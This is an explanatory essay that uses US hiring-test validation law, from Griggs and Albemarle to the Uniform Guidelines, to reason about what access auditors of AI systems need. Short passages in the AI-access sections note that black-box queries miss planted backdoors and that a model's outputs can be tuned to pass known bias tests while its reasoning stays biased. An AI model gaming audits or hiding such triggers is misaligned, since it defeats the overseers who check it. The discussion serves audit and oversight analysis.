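# What hiring-test validation law teaches about audit access to AI systems

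## What a validity study and an AI audit try to show

A validity study is research into whether test scores support the conclusions people draw from them. In hiring, the conclusion is usually that a person with a higher score will do the job better. An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system for risks and for compliance with stated requirements. Psychologists and employment lawyers developed validity studies over decades, while computer scientists and regulators are still working out how to audit AI. In both, one party has to justify a test or AI system and another has to judge that justification, often without seeing how the test or system works.

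Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it covers neutral practices as well as deliberate exclusion. If a test screens out one group much more than another, the employer is liable unless it can show that the test is related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact liability. It has led to a long dispute over what counts as proof and who may inspect it, and AI developers are now entering a similar one. Both disputes raise the question of what a checker must be able to see when someone has to justify a system that others cannot see into.

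An AI audit has to cover more than a validity study does. An employer validates a hiring test for one job, while evaluators check a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) across a great many uses and look for harms that may turn up only once in a very large number of conversations.

### One test, two questions

A hypothetical county hires emergency dispatchers to answer emergency calls and send out ambulances. Applicants take a 40-question written test, and the county hires everyone who gets at least 28 right.

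The test is a selection procedure, and so is almost anything else the county might use to choose people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, wrote the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) with three other agencies. The guidelines cover any measure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision, including casual interviews and unscored application forms. *Select Issues*, the EEOC's later guidance on algorithms in hiring, extended the same definition to software such as resume scanners and programs that score video interviews. The EEOC now plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, and the federal personnel office, OPM (2026), has removed references to them from its own rules, citing a Justice Department opinion that they are unlawful. Employers would still be liable under Title VII itself, according to the National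 Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

A test has adverse impact if it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another. Suppose 200 white and 100 Black applicants take a test, and 120 of the white applicants and 36 of the Black applicants pass. The selection rates are 60% and 36%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, any ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact.

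To get this far, a checker needs data on who applied, which group they belong to, how they scored and what the county decided, but she does not need to see the test questions. The EEOC does the same arithmetic for a personality test that an algorithm scores. In its example, 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%) advance, a ratio of 0.5. The calculation does not depend on what the algorithm measures.

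Whether the score has anything to do with the job is a separate matter, and a harder one. Here the test score is the predictor. The criterion is the measure of job performance against which the county checks it, perhaps the share of calls that a dispatcher handles correctly in the first six months. Sackett, Putka and McCloy, in *The Concept of Validity and the Process of Validation*, call the step from one to the other the predictive inference. The usual way to test it is with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if people with higher scores reliably perform better, close to 0 if there is no straight-line relation, and negative if they perform worse. For scores $x$ and performance $y$, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the formula is

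$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose the county checks five of its new dispatchers. They scored 28, 30, 32, 34 and 36 on the test and, in the same order, handled 82, 80, 88, 85 and 90 out of 100 calls correctly. The numerator is 42 and the denominator is about 52, so $r$ is about 0.81.

That correlation is very weak evidence, despite its size. With only five people, a correlation at least that far from zero would appear about one time in ten even if scores and performance were unrelated. The data also include nobody who scored below 28, because the county did not hire them, so the study gives no direct evidence about the people the test kept out. Under the EEOC guidelines, both problems bear on whether a meaningful study is feasible. An employer needs enough people, a wide enough range of scores, and a measure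 of performance that is unbiased, reliable and relevant.

The county could also have run a concurrent study, giving the test to its current dispatchers and comparing their scores with their managers' ratings. A predictive study starts with applicants and waits to see how the hired ones do. *Guidance for the Interpretation of Validity Coefficients*, published by the test seller SHL, reports that concurrent studies are more common, partly because employers need evidence before they start using a test. The drawback is that current staff may differ from applicants, for example in experience.

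All of this concerns criterion-related validity, which an employer demonstrates with data showing that test scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance. A test has content validity if it is a representative sample of the work, as typing addresses from recorded calls might be. It has construct validity if it measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well, such as the ability to keep several facts in mind under pressure.

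Psychologists have mostly stopped treating these legal categories as separate kinds of validity. The main professional statement in the United States is the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and two other professional bodies. According to AERA, the current edition dates from 2014. Its chapter *Validity* treats validity as a single concept supported by several kinds of evidence. Validity applies to an interpretation of scores for a particular use, and the chapter rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. A test that predicts accuracy on emergency calls may be useless for picking shift supervisors, so a county that wanted to use it for promotions would need fresh evidence.

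A strong correlation is not ordinarily enough to justify a hiring test under the Standards either. The criterion may be bad. If managers give their friends high ratings, a test that predicts ratings predicts who is friends with the managers. The test may also leave out part of what it should measure, or measure something it shouldn't. If the dispatcher test uses harder vocabulary than the job does, it is partly a vocabulary test, and applicants who grew up speaking another language will lose points over words the job doesn't require. Someone who reads the questions has a fair chance of spotting this problem, but someone who has only the pass rates and the correlation could easily miss it.

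The two questions can have different answers. If the county drew names from a hat, every group would pass at about the same rate, but the procedure would measure nothing. A test with a large adverse impact can still predict performance well, which gives the employer a defense. The Uniform Guidelines do not require a validity study where there is no adverse impact, so an employer whose test has none may never have to address the second question. An AI hiring tool can likewise pass a bias audit without having a validation study. Workplace Privacy Report, a law-firm blog, told employers in May 2026 to distinguish a bias audit, which compares outcomes across groups, from validation, which concerns whether the tool is job-related.

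### What there is to look at in an AI system

The county could replace its written test with a program that scores each application. The program's inputs would be the text of the application and any variables the vendor extracts from it, called features, such as years of experience or distance from the workplace.

The developer builds the program from training data, which is a set of examples. According to the EEOC, developers of AI hiring tools usually rely partly on the computer to work out from data what to base decisions on. No one writes the questions, so the choice of training data determines much of what a test author used to decide, and it can hide the criterion. A program trained on the county's past hiring decisions imitates the managers who made them, while one trained on how accurately past dispatchers handled calls predicts something about the job. The two programs could produce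 similar scores.

The model's internals include its weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Gradients measure how much an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Developers also put other software around a model, such as filters that block certain requests before they reach it or certain answers before anyone reads them.

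Researchers who study model internals also use the word "feature" in a second sense, for a learned pattern that shows up in a model's activations. For example, one might be active whenever a text is about a medical emergency. A vendor can list the input features of a hiring program, much like the column headings of a spreadsheet, but no such list exists for learned features. Researchers have to search for them, and the developer may not know they are there.

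### Four kinds of access

The terms for what an outsider may examine come largely from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, where they argued that queries alone are not enough.

With black-box access, an evaluator can write inputs, run them through the system and study the outputs. She could send the county's program two applications that are identical except for the name and compare the scores. With a chatbot, she could run a standard set of test questions or try to get it to give harmful instructions. If it refuses, she may not know whether the model or its filters were responsible, because she cannot examine them separately.

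Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly the probability that a language model assigned to each possible next word. With those probabilities, an evaluator can see when the model nearly gave a harmful answer and adjust her next attempt.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect everything inside a model, including its weights, activations, and gradients, and train it further, which engineers call fine-tuning. With gradients, she can calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, rather than search by trial and error as she would with queries alone. She can also look for features the model has learned, and fine-tune it to test whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Casper and colleagues describe a variant called "de facto" white-box access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights.

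Outside-the-box access covers information about the system: training data, code, documentation, and the developer's own test results. In the paper's scheme, it is a separate kind of access rather than a level above white-box access, so an evaluator who has every weight still cannot evaluate the training data or the development methods unless the developer supplies them. The training records are the obvious place to find out whether the county's program imitates old managers or predicts good dispatching. Developers vary widely in how much they supply, and a model card, a short summary document that accompanies a model, is far less informative than full records of training and testing.

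The materials from a hiring test roughly correspond to the kinds of information an AI auditor might get. Applicant data resembles a log of a model's inputs and outputs, the test booklet and scoring key resemble its internals, and the report of a validity study is outside-the-box information. The comparison with internals is the weakest, because a psychologist can read the booklet in an hour, while a model's weights are a very long list of numbers that takes research to interpret.

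Whether a checker needs to see how a system works, beyond its outputs, depends on the claim being checked. The *Validity* chapter gives the example of a test of mathematical reasoning, where it matters whether people are actually reasoning or applying a memorized routine that happens to fit those particular items. To find out, researchers question test takers about their methods or record their response times. Casper and colleagues warn that an AI system may likewise satisfy simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases alone. But the Standards also allow that evidence about process may not be needed where the only claim is that someone got the right answer. Checking that a hiring program passed applicants at similar rates last year requires records of outcomes, while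 checking that it judges applicants on their ability also requires evidence of how it reaches its decisions.

### One job against many uses

The county can begin its validity study with a job analysis, a detailed statement of what dispatchers do, but no one can write the equivalent for a frontier model, which one company may sell to programmers, hospitals and schoolchildren. Under the Standards' reasoning, the unqualified statement "this model is safe" is flawed in the same way as the phrase "the validity of the test", because each use would need its own support.

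A sample large enough to validate a hiring test can be too small to reveal a rare harm from an AI system. Impact ratios and correlations summarize whole groups of people, and a few hundred applicants can be enough to estimate them usefully. But suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of every 100,000, and an evaluator tries 10,000 conversations. The chance that she sees no failure is $(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000}$, or about 90%. If the public has a million conversations a day with the model, the model will give dangerous help about ten times a day.

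Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the evaluator's conversations resemble those of real users. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model. If the trigger is a phrase no tester would think to type, another 10,000 ordinary conversations will hardly improve her odds of finding it.

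## What courts and Congress required employers to prove, 1964 to 2009

Congress and the courts took from 1964 to 1991 to settle what an employer must prove about a written hiring test, and lawyers still dispute the result, even though a written test for a known job is much easier to judge than a frontier model. Each change in what an employer had to prove also changed which records a challenger needed to see.

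### The protection for professionally developed tests

Section 703(h) of Title VII lets an employer act on the results of "any professionally developed ability test", provided that the test, its administration and the action taken are not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". This provision resulted from two amendments on testing that John Tower, a Texas Republican, offered during the Senate debate in 1964.

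An employer could read this provision as a safe harbor for any professionally developed test that was not meant to discriminate. The word "used" allowed a stricter reading, because a test can have discriminatory results that nobody designed or intended. *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (Garrow, 2014) quotes a commentator who noticed this in 1965. The EEOC's early guidelines permitted only job-related tests. In 1970 Frederick Heebe, a federal judge in Louisiana, ruled that a paper company's tests were "used to discriminate" because they greatly favored white workers without any business necessity.

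A court applying the lenient reading needed to know little more than who had developed the test and why the employer had adopted it. The stricter reading also required the court to know how each group had scored and what the job involved.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Supreme Court took the stricter view in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in a separate, lower-paid tier of laboring jobs. In 1955 it began to require a high school education for any job above laborer. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring a diploma for laborers who wanted to transfer and introduced two tests.

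The two tests were the Wonderlic, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. Workers had to reach the national median on both. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a vice president testified that the company had judged that the requirements would improve its workforce in general. Nobody had meaningfully studied whether they predicted performance in any job.

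Julius Chambers, a civil rights lawyer, filed suit for 13 Black laborers in October 1966. The trial judge ruled for the company, and two of three appeal judges upheld the tests and the diploma requirement. The third, Simon Sobeloff, argued that an employer could keep a practice that excluded Black workers only if the business had a legitimate need for it. A unanimous Supreme Court adopted much of his reasoning.

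The plaintiffs first had to show that the requirements disqualified Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, but the figures in the *Griggs* opinion did not describe Duke Power's own workers. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white and 6% of Black test takers passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, an impact ratio of about 0.1.

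Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that once plaintiffs have shown such an effect, the employer must show that the requirement has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". Good intentions are no defense. Employers may still use tests, but a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

Some legal scholars have called Duke Power a poor basis for a general rule. A company with a history of segregation that introduces tests on the day the law takes effect may well be discriminating on purpose, and a court could have said so without holding other employers liable for effects they never intended. Duke Power also had no validity study, so the justices did not have to decide what a good one would look like.

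### The study in Albemarle Paper v. Moody

The Albemarle Paper Company did have a validation study, but barely. Its mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, had reserved skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. By then it also required applicants for those jobs to score 100 on the Beta, a nonverbal test dating from the First World War, and 18 on either of two forms of the Wonderlic test. The company took the Wonderlic cutoff from a national norm and did not try to check whether that score was relevant to the jobs.

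Four months before the 1971 trial, the company hired Joseph Tiffin, an industrial psychologist, to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent study of its current workers. Plant officials carried it out without his supervision. They collected scores for 105 employees in ten groups of jobs, and two supervisors ranked the workers in each group against one another.

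For each group Tiffin calculated a phi coefficient, which is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Suppose a group has ten workers, five with high rankings and five with low ones, and that four of the high-ranked workers and one of the low-ranked workers pass the test. Then

$$\phi = \frac{(4 \times 4) - (1 \times 1)}{\sqrt{5 \times 5 \times 5 \times 5}} = 0.6$$

With ten people, chance alone would give a result at least that far from zero about one time in five. Tiffin counted a correlation as significant only if chance would produce it at most five times in 100, and his groups averaged about ten people. He found significant correlations in two of the ten groups for the combination of tests the company required.

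The trial judge accepted this as proof that the tests were job-related. The U.S. Supreme Court did not, and it identified four defects.

The company was using the tests for jobs outside the study. The EEOC's *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, filed in April 1975, showed this by comparing Tiffin's report with a stipulation, a statement of facts that both sides had accepted. The stipulation listed 13 lines of progression, or job ladders, whose applicants had to take the tests. By the brief's count, Tiffin's report covered jobs in only eight of them.

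An employer may extend a test to a job it has not studied if that job does not differ significantly from the jobs it has studied. Tiffin had done no job analysis at the mill, so nobody could tell whether the jobs there differed significantly. He had no written job descriptions and spoke to no supervisors during his visit. The company answered that it hired people into a common pool and could not predict which line would need them. The government lawyers replied that flexibility is not the same as business necessity.

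The justices also took the uneven results in Tiffin's report as a sign that the jobs differed. But groups of about ten people would give uneven results even if the tests predicted performance equally well for every job.

The criterion was flawed because supervisors were instructed to decide which workers did a better job "irrespective of the job that they were actually doing", and each group contained several different jobs. A supervisor might have to rank a caustic operator against a lime kiln operator, though nobody had established that the two did similar work. The justices concluded that there was no way to know what the supervisors had been judging.

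A high correlation could not fix this problem. The EEOC brief gives the example of a job that needs dexterity and concentration, where supervisors reward speed and demeanor. A test of speed would correlate well with their rankings but measure nothing the job requires. The supervisors in the actual case may also have known the test scores when they ranked employees. The Supreme Court stated that they did not, but according to the brief, Tiffin had taken no precautions and did not know whether they had seen the scores.

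The third defect, revealed by Tiffin's testimony, was that most of the jobs he picked were near the top of their lines, while new employees start at the bottom. He explained that workers would reach those jobs if they stayed long enough. The justices accepted that an employer may test for a higher job if most new employees will reach it within a reasonable time. Determining that requires promotion records, and the trial judge had made no findings on the question.

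The remaining defect was that the employees tested differed from the applicants who had to pass the tests. Of the 105 employees, 101 were white, and all of them already had experience at the mill. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. Years of segregation had probably made a separate study of Black workers in senior jobs impossible, but the company had not shown that such a study was impossible for lower-level jobs.

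Worse for the company, the same data showed that some employees in fairly senior jobs had scored as low as 8 on the Wonderlic, when applicants needed 18. White workers were holding skilled jobs that the test would have kept them out of.

The company also said it had validated the Beta and Bennett tests at the mill when it introduced them. It had kept no record, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to rely on plant officials' memories. In a footnote, the Court warned that judges must examine with great care any study that an interested party closely controls on the eve of a trial. It sent the case back to the trial court, which could allow the company to use the tests provisionally while it tried again to validate them.

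None of the four objections depended on the questions in the Beta or the Wonderlic. A checker could have seen from Tiffin's correlations alone that the tests did well in some groups and badly in others. To find the other problems, she would have needed the supervisors' instructions, the list of jobs, the list of people tested and a chance to question the man who designed the study. For an AI system, nearly all of this would count as outside-the-box access. The equivalent records would describe who graded the model's answers, what instructions the graders had, and how closely the test questions resembled the intended use.

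### A fair total and an unfair step

Connecticut's welfare department used a written exam as the first step in choosing permanent supervisors. In December 1978, 329 people took it, of whom 48 identified themselves as Black and 259 as white. According to counts a lawyer gave the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument, 26 of the Black candidates (54%) and 206 of the white candidates (79.5%) passed. The ratio of the two rates was 0.68, well below four-fifths. It would probably have been lower if the state had not reduced the pass mark to 65, apparently to soften the effect on Black candidates.

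Four Black employees who failed, including Winnie Teal, sued. They had been provisional supervisors for almost two years. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of those who had passed, 11 of them Black and 35 white. That was 22.9% of the Black candidates who had started the process and 13.5% of the white candidates, so the state argued that it could not have discriminated against Black candidates.

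The two stages had pulled in opposite directions. Among those who passed the examination, the state promoted 11 of 26 Black candidates (42%) and 35 of 206 white candidates (17%). If the Black rate is divided by the white rate at each stage, the overall ratio is the product:

$$0.681 \times 2.490 \approx 1.70$$

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that an employer could not use its final promotion totals to defend an examination that screened out Black candidates disproportionately. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that promoting 11 Black candidates did not help the 22 who had failed the examination. The state still had to show that the examination measured skills the job required.

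Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought it inconsistent to let the plaintiffs use group statistics to show discrimination but stop the employer from answering with group statistics of its own. That is a fair point, but it does not justify requiring anyone to pass a test that may have nothing to do with the job.

A checker who received only the final promotions would have found a substantial disadvantage to white candidates and no sign of one to Black candidates. She needed applicant data for each step to find the one that disadvantaged Black candidates. In an AI system, a recruiter's corrections or a filter placed after the model can hide a similar disadvantage by offsetting it. The overall result then depends on the correction or filter staying in place.

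### Who loses when the evidence is missing

Many employers rely on interviews and managers' opinions instead of tests with a pass mark. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had lost several promotions to white colleagues at a bank that left such decisions to its supervisors' judgment. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court justices agreed that disparate impact liability can apply to subjective decisions, because otherwise an employer could escape it by adding an interview to its test.

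Employers objected that subjective judgments could not be validated. The *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank and Trust Brief Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of the employee, described methods for validating interviews, rating scales and experience requirements. Four justices were more concerned that employers would face liability for any statistical imbalance. They thought a plaintiff had to isolate the specific practice that caused the imbalance.

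A majority adopted that requirement a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Most cannery workers at an Alaska salmon company were nonwhite, while most workers in its other jobs were white. The majority decided that this comparison was not sufficient proof because, if raw imbalances were enough, the only practical option for many employers would be racial quotas. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion behind the current attack on the Uniform Guidelines, quotes this reasoning.

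*Wards Cove* also changed who had to persuade the court. The employer now only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiff then had to convince the judge that the justification was inadequate. This change matters most when there is little evidence. A company that kept no record of why it chose a test, as at Albemarle, loses if it has the burden of persuasion but may well win if the plaintiff has it.

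In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved the burden of proof back to employers and wrote disparate impact liability into Title VII. Garrow describes the Act as reversing *Wards Cove* and returning to *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel reads it more narrowly, because the Act kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a specific practice.

A case that reaches trial now goes through three steps, each requiring different evidence. First, the challenger must use applicant data to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Second, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", which requires a job analysis and a validity study, or other convincing evidence about the work.

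If the employer succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less adverse impact, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose the dispatcher test predicts accuracy on emergency calls with a correlation of 0.30 and has an impact ratio of 0.6. A typing exercise based on recorded calls might predict accuracy just as well with a ratio of 0.85, and a county that refused to switch could be liable even though its test is valid. The idea goes back to *Albemarle*, where the U.S. Supreme Court treated such an alternative as evidence that the employer's stated reason was a pretext.

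### When nobody can separate the parts

The 1991 Act makes an exception to the rule about specific practices. If a challenger demonstrates that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

Examining each part of a hiring program separately can miss an adverse impact of the whole. For example, a program might advance only applicants who live near the workplace and have no gaps in their work history. Of 100 white applicants, 50 live nearby and 50 have no gaps, and the figures for 100 Black applicants are the same, so each requirement by itself has an impact ratio of 1. But 40 of the white applicants and only 10 of the Black applicants meet both requirements, so the program as a whole has an impact ratio of 0.25. A challenger who had to show that one requirement had an adverse impact by itself could not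 do so.

Anyone can read the two rules in that program, but a trained model may combine hundreds of input features using weights that no person chose. Even its developer may be unable to say which combination produced a disparity. Without the exception, the less an employer understood about its model, the harder the model would be to challenge. The exception lets a challenger start from the model's overall selection rates, and the employer then has to justify the model as a whole.

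The challenger still has to prove that the elements are inseparable, which an employer can plausibly dispute. Software is easier to take apart than a manager's judgment, because the employer can remove one input, score everyone again and see what changes. This experiment is not conclusive, since a model may recover much of the missing information from other inputs, but a challenger who cannot run the model will struggle to contest the result. The exception would also not necessarily cover a whole hiring process. If a program scores applicants and a recruiter then interviews the best of them, those are two stages, each with its own selection rate, as in *Teal*.

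The exception also helps her little at the third step. Overall selection rates may be enough to show that a model has an adverse impact, but she would probably need the training data or the ability to test variants to show that a different model would do the job equally well with less impact. Disputes over what employers must hand over in a lawsuit are largely about this kind of evidence.

### Ricci and the pressure to adjust the numbers

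New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters in 2003. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Eighteen white firefighters, one of them Hispanic, sued (Dorf 2009, *The Supreme Court Decides the New Haven Firefighter Case*).

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that discarding test results because of race is discrimination unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise face disparate impact liability. Unequal pass rates alone do not provide that basis. The city would have been liable only if the examinations were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The city had not asked the company that wrote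 the examinations for a technical report on their validity, although its contract provided for one.

The case revived the worry about quotas from *Wards Cove*. In a separate opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that disparate impact liability puts "a racial thumb on the scales", because it requires employers to look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. The Office of Legal Counsel made the same argument in 2026. *Teal* partly supports this argument, since Connecticut lowered its pass mark after seeing how Black candidates had scored.

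Defenders of the law can reply that an employer has other ways to comply. It can drop a test that does not predict performance. If it proves that the test does predict performance, it can keep the test despite unequal pass rates, unless someone identifies a better alternative. Under *Teal*, an employer cannot defend a test by balancing the final numbers, and since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different pass marks by race. On this view, New Haven's mistake was choosing a poor test. According to Ballotpedia's *Ricci v. DeStefano*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the majority had ignored flaws in the examinations and better tests used in other cities. Ware (2017) also argues that the new "strong basis" standard was unwarranted.

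How well this answers the objection depends on the cost of proof. An employer has little reason to tamper with the results if it can validate a test cheaply and predict whether a court will accept the study. But if the study is expensive and a court may reject it, as happened with Tiffin's, a cautious employer may prefer to change the numbers. Vendors of hiring software face a similar temptation. Impact ratios are easy to calculate, and a vendor can tune a model until they look acceptable without finding out whether its scores predict anything about the job.

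## The Uniform Guidelines and the record an employer had to keep, 1978 to 2026

In the Albemarle Paper case, nobody could establish what supervisors had been judging when they ranked their workers. Three years later, in August 1978, the federal government published the Uniform Guidelines, which included a long list of what an employer should record about a test. The EEOC, the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission each adopted the text in their own regulations, replacing the two differing sets of guidelines that agencies had used until then.

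Under the Guidelines, an employer should keep records of who gets through its selection process. If the process has an adverse impact, the employer should also have evidence that the parts causing that impact are valid.

### Counting who gets through

An employer with more than 100 employees should check the results of its selection process for each job at least once a year. The check covers men and women, and every racial or ethnic group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force. Smaller employers can keep simpler records of how many people from each group applied, how many they hired, promoted or let go, and which selection procedures they used.

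Agencies generally apply the four-fifths rule to these results. In the EEOC's personality test example, 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%) advanced. At least 20 Black applicants would have had to advance to satisfy the rule.

A ratio alone does not show whether the gap could be luck. A common way to check is to divide the gap between two selection rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

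$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and $p$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. For the personality test, $z$ is 0.30 divided by about 0.097, or 3.1. If the two groups had the same chance of advancing, a gap at least that wide would appear about twice in 1,000 tries.

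Now suppose that 6 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants advance. The rates and the ratio are the same as before. But picking nine of those 20 people at random would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in three. Under the EEOC's text, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. An agency can then look at results over a longer period or from similar use of the same test elsewhere.

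Large numbers cause the opposite problem. If a program screens 10,000 white and 10,000 Black applicants and advances 60% of the white applicants and 54% of the Black applicants, the ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 600 fewer Black applicants have advanced, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Under the Guidelines, a difference that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Software that screens applications for a large company can easily process this many, so an AI hiring tool with a ratio of 0.9 may still have an adverse impact.

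If an employer kept no records of adverse impact and employed noticeably fewer people from a group than the labor market would suggest, agencies could infer that its selection process had an adverse impact. The rule is sensible for any system of audits, because without it the employers that kept the worst records would be the hardest to challenge.

The Guidelines required less for the separate steps of a selection process. If the final totals showed no adverse impact, agencies would not usually expect an employer to examine each step or keep impact records for it. Four years later, in *Teal*, the Supreme Court refused to accept balanced totals as a defense. The ruling did not strike down the agencies' policy, which only described how they would use their own discretion. An employer could therefore be liable for a single step but have no duty under the Guidelines to keep the figures that would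 show that step's adverse impact.

### What a validity study had to document

If the county's dispatcher test has an adverse impact, the county needs a report on its validation study that is complete enough for someone else to evaluate the study directly. The Guidelines mark some items in the report "essential". A report that lacks one is incomplete, unless the employer shows that the information was unavailable for reasons beyond its control or irrelevant to its study.

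A criterion-related study begins with an analysis of the job. The county should describe how it analyzed the dispatchers' work, what they do, and how it decided which duties matter most, for example by the time each one takes or the consequences of a mistake. If it groups several jobs together, as Albemarle's consultant did, it has to justify the grouping. An employer doesn't need a full job analysis to use some plain measures, such as error rates or absences, if it can show that they matter in that job.

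The report should then explain why the county chose its criterion and how it observed, recorded and scored that criterion. If managers rated the dispatchers, it is essential to include the rating forms, the instructions to the raters and an account of what the county did to keep bias out of the ratings. A separate technical standard calls for safeguards to keep test scores from influencing the ratings.

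For the sample, the essential items are how the county chose the people it studied, their race and sex, and the size of each group. A comparison between the sample and the local labor market is only "desirable", so a report could omit it and still be complete, even though a mismatch between the two was one of the defects in Albemarle's study. The technical standards do call for a representative sample where feasible.

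The results should include averages and spreads for test scores and job performance, and every relationship the county investigated between the two, for each sizable group and for everyone together. The county should report every relationship because a reader who sees only a successful test will think it works, even if it passed by chance. If an employer tries 20 tests unrelated to the job, the chance that at least one will pass the usual significance threshold is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

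An analyst makes a similar error by using one group of workers to calculate the best weights for the parts of a test and then reporting how well the weighted score predicts performance in that same group. The EEOC's text warns that this inflates the validity estimate, and recommends a large sample or cross-validation, which means checking the weights on different people. Developers of AI systems hold back test data for the same reason.

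The county should also explain any statistical correction and give the uncorrected figure. Managers' ratings are noisy, and noise in the criterion lowers its correlation with the test. Analysts often correct for this by dividing the observed correlation $r$ by the square root of the ratings' reliability $r_{yy}$, a number from 0 to 1 for how consistent the ratings are:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{yy}}}$$

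An observed correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.30 when corrected for a reliability of 0.64. If the analyst instead assumes a reliability of 0.36, the same data give a corrected correlation of 0.40. The correction is legitimate, but a reader who has only the corrected figure cannot tell how much of it comes from the assumed reliability.

The Guidelines set no minimum correlation. A test generally counted as related to the criterion if chance would produce the result no more than one time in 20. With 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.02 met that standard, so agencies were to look closely at any test that combined a large sample, a low correlation and a large adverse impact.

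An employer with enough workers to study should also investigate whether the test is unfair to a group. Under the Guidelines, a test may be unfair if the group scores lower on it but does not perform correspondingly worse on the job. Small employers with their own tests are mostly exempt because they could not get a reliable answer.

The remaining essential items are which other tests the county considered, what their impact was, and what it concluded about them. The record also has to explain how the county set the passing score and give the weights of the test's parts if they differ. A study that supports a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants, which can have a larger adverse impact.

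A content validity study has fewer statistics and more description. The county has to identify which part of the dispatcher's work each test item represents, and compare the test's setting and difficulty with the job's. This approach suits a typing exercise, but the Guidelines rule it out for tests of traits such as intelligence, personality, judgment and leadership. The vendor of a program that scores leadership from video interviews could not defend it by pointing out that the job requires leadership.

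If that vendor tried a construct validity study, it would have to define leadership and show that the program measures it and that leadership as measured improves performance on important parts of the job. The Guidelines call this an "extensive and arduous effort", and it usually requires a criterion-related study as well.

A report should describe the steps taken to ensure that the data and analysis are accurate and complete, but that item is not marked essential for any of the three kinds of study. An employer could therefore submit a report that counted as complete without saying whether anyone had checked the numbers.

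The Guidelines partly make up for this by requiring employers to keep the source data. For a criterion-related study, these are each person's test and performance scores, race, sex, age and experience, and each rater's ratings, but no names. The employer does not have to submit the data with the report but must show them to an enforcement agency on request, so an agency that doubted a correlation could recalculate it.

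### Why a good reputation was not enough

Suppose a vendor tells the county that its test is called the Emergency Judgment Inventory, that a famous psychologist designed it, and that 300 other counties use it. Under section 9 of the Guidelines, none of these claims can replace evidence of validity. The section excludes a test's name, its general reputation, promotional material, usage figures, testimonials, and the credentials of sellers and consultants.

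These are poor evidence because a bad test could have all of them. Employers may buy a test because other employers did, the seller earns the same fee whether the test is good or bad, and few employers ever find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

The EEOC's text told agencies to take into account a thorough job analysis and careful development, because these make a test more likely to be valid. But an employer still needed documented results. By the same standard, an AI developer's reputation for caution, or a description of its safety process, would be a reason to expect good results from a model but not a substitute for documenting them.

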